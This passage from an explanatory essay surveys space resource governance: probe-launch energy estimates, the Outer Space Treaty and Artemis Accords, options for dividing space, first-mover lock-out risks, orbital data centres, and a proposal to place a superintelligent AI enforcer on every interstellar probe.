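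Other star systems matter because whoever settles them first may keep them permanently. A probe wouldn't have to carry living people, only information and the machinery to start building when it arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Sun gives off enough energy in less than a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, one for each galaxy they think such probes could reach. (They later used a figure of 20 billion.) The probes could reach the nearest ten star systems in around a decade and most of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years.

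These figures are physical minimums that leave out wasted energy. Nobody knows how to build a probe that could survive the journey and stop at its destination. Settled systems might also be harder to defend than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a few launches could determine who owns almost everything.

### Who can own an asteroid?

The main agreement on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It lets all countries explore and use space, but no country may claim any part of it as territory, even by occupying it. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there. The treaty has no clear rule on whether a company may own what it extracts.

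In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they obtain in space. The Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* explains that a company can own the pieces it takes from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. Critics objected that the United States had acted alone and bypassed the United Nations committee on space.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and its partners began signing in 2020, support the American position. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory. Members can also set up "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid interfering. The Accords aren't legally binding, and China and Russia have not signed them.

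The distinction between an asteroid and its pieces works for small samples, but a company that dismantled a whole asteroid would own all of it without ever having claimed it. MacAskill therefore wants rules for small-scale mining that would still make sense on a vastly larger scale. He also notes that the Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were secondary, although it contains far more resources than the Moon.

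### Dividing space

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever takes a resource keeps it | Rewards speed and could give one country nearly everything |
| Equal shares | Everyone receives the same share | Someone has to decide who counts as a person |
| Moratorium | Nobody takes large amounts for now | Countries in the lead have little reason to wait |
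| Trigger | Restrictions begin once activity reaches a set level | Growth may be too fast by then |

MacAskill expects resources in space to go by default to whoever claims them first, a rule he calls "seizers keepers", because it needs no agreement. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* uses the settlement of Oklahoma as a warning. The land office there had recorded about 5,000 disputed claims by 1892. The government usually cancelled claims that people had made too early, but many claimants used or sold the land while their cases dragged on. Farmers also hesitated to plant crops they might not be able to harvest. Officials could evict a farmer, but removing robotic factories spread across the asteroids would be much harder. New America suggests treating space more like the oceans.

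If ten billion galaxies were divided equally among the roughly eight billion people alive today, each person would get slightly more than one. But if a trillion digital minds also had claims, each share would fall to about a hundredth of a galaxy. Anyone who could copy themselves could also collect extra shares, just as they could collect extra votes. Giving shares only to people alive on a certain date would prevent this, but it would exclude nearly everyone who will ever live. People who don't want a distant galaxy could trade theirs away, though society might still want to ban some uses of galaxies, such as creating beings who suffer.

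A moratorium would postpone these questions. Waiting a century to set out for other star systems would make little difference, since the journey would take billions of years. A moratorium within the solar system would be harder to keep, because the resources would be useful immediately and a country that cheated could gain a lasting advantage.

Restrictions that take effect only after a trigger would require less of countries now. MacAskill suggests that they might start when an intelligence explosion begins, or when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If Earth's economy then stayed the same size, the space economy would match it in fewer than seven doublings. Governments would have over six years to enforce the rules before then if the space economy doubled every year, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. They would also have to agree on what counts as part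 of the space economy, because including satellite television and navigation services sold on Earth would bring the threshold much closer.

### Could a first mover shut everyone else out?

*First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas) points out that military planners often say moving first in space is an advantage without explaining what they mean. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) asks whether moving first could bring a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, and gives three possible outcomes.

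| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The balance of power in space mostly reflects the one on Earth | about 10% |
| Growth in space gives the first mover a large lead, but a well-resourced rival could still catch up | about 85% |
| The first mover keeps rivals out by force and gains a decisive advantage | about 5% |

These figures come from estimating what it would cost to keep rivals out and considering how rivals might respond. In "soft lock-out", the leader takes the best orbits and Moon sites first. This would add about $49–73 billion (roughly 5–7%) to the cost of a rival's $1 trillion space programme, too little to stop a determined country.

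In "hard lock-out", the leader uses weapons in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system covering today's fixed launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up, and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford this. It is already pursuing a similar missile defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. But rivals could launch many rockets at once, destroy the orbiting weapons or threaten war on Earth. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to keep rivals out of space long enough for its space industry to outgrow the rest of the world.

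The percentages are judgements, and the 85% depends mostly on growth in space; lock-out adds only a little. The United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in regular use, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). Parrack expects the country to build the means of hard lock-out but not use them.

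The missile defence programme may also disappoint. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* reports that the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about seven decades without showing that it can stop even one missile under realistic conditions. This record is a reason to doubt any plan based on interceptors. Stopping a space programme is easier in one respect, though, because missing one rocket does not let a rival build a space industry, whereas missing one nuclear missile can mean losing a city.

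In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a reader, Tom, doubts that space would decide the contest. Industry could grow so much on Earth that one country might dominate the others before it needed to expand into space. Energy use could double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, though waste heat would become a serious problem earlier. If two countries started equal and one doubled its economy every year while the other doubled every two years, the faster one would be 64 times as large after 12 years. If one country wins this way, space law would do little to determine the winner, though it could still affect what that country does afterwards.

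### A nightwatchman on every probe

Settlers near other stars would be beyond the reach of any government on Earth. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy broke a promise, people here wouldn't find out for over two million years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor, therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI enforcer. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property.

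Delaney and Taylor worry that a single rogue settlement could waste resources in a race to claim more of them, or create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might even destroy everything around it, if physics allows a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. Each settlement might be very unlikely to do any of these, but if a billion star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming dangerous, about a thousand would.

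The scheme would work as follows.

1. People agree on a short universal code before any probe leaves, after as much reflection as they need.
2. The nightwatchman on each probe keeps enough power in the new settlement that nobody there can overcome it.
3. It prevents violations of the code and otherwise lets the inhabitants govern themselves. It could also enforce contracts between distant settlements if both sides asked it to.
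4. It stops new probes from leaving unless they carry a nightwatchman too.
5. It accepts updates to the code from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote.

The greatest drawback is that it would lock in a set of rules, which could prevent moral progress if they were too broad or too hard to change. But if they were too easy to change, someone could rewrite them for their own purposes. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch every settlement closely enough to detect dangerous weapons and unauthorised launches, which many people would see as a serious loss of freedom and privacy.

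Using several nightwatchman designs instead of one makes it less likely that every settlement is unprotected, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every settlement is unprotected. With ten, that chance is negligible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed is almost 10%. Using several designs is therefore better if a rogue settlement harms only itself, but much worse if one settlement could destroy all the others.

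Delaney and Taylor would not trust any present government with such power. They say they would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Developers can offer nothing close to that guarantee for today's systems. The proposal therefore supports delaying the first probes more than it supports designing their nightwatchmen now.

### Data centres in orbit

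AI companies may soon have a commercial reason to expand into space. Google, SpaceX and others have announced plans for data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Parrack and Moorhouse, estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on Earth.

The cost of computing in orbit depends mainly on launch prices. In one model, made when launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram, running a gigawatt of computing for five years costs about $38 billion in a grid-connected data centre on Earth. In orbit it would cost $48 billion if launches fell to $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50, though the two cheaper cases also assume lighter equipment. Cooling is manageable, but nobody can replace broken chips. If 9% fail each year, only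 about 62% still work after five years.

Parrack and Moorhouse think orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could provide much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. In their slow scenario, companies launch about 4 gigawatts in 2031, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts built on Earth by 2030. The consultancy BCG is more doubtful. It estimates that orbital data centres currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth, and thinks they are unlikely to compete on price even once they become technically feasible at scale. Fair Observer's *A Space Revolution Is Imminent* reports that Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026. SpaceX still has to show that it can routinely recover and reuse the whole rocket.

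Parrack and Moorhouse assume no transformative AI, so their dates are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, when robots might build rockets far faster. Large orbital data centres could also make AI harder to regulate. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so companies might register their data centres in a country with lenient rules. SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, could end up controlling both the rockets and much of the computing power.

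### Is either field urgent?

The case for starting now is stronger for digital minds than for space resources. As AI systems gain lasting memories and personalities, the question of how to treat them will become harder to avoid. MacAskill expects public interest to grow. He thinks even preliminary work on economic and political rights for digital minds could be valuable, because most discussion so far has been about consciousness and welfare. Company practices and the first state laws are already setting precedents.

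Forethought's researchers are less confident that space governance matters now, since space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion, when superintelligent advisers could help to write the rules. MacAskill nevertheless thinks permanent decisions are more likely about space than about digital rights, and that widespread settlement may begin only a few years after people realise it is coming. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also gives more immediate reasons to improve space law: satellites in low orbit are critical infrastructure that may be easy to disable, and disputes over liability could make war between great powers more likely.

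A few people could do useful work on space law without planning how to govern the whole galaxy. MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause barring anyone from leaving the solar system or claiming anything beyond it without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for scientific missions. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone in government expects it to matter within the next few decades.
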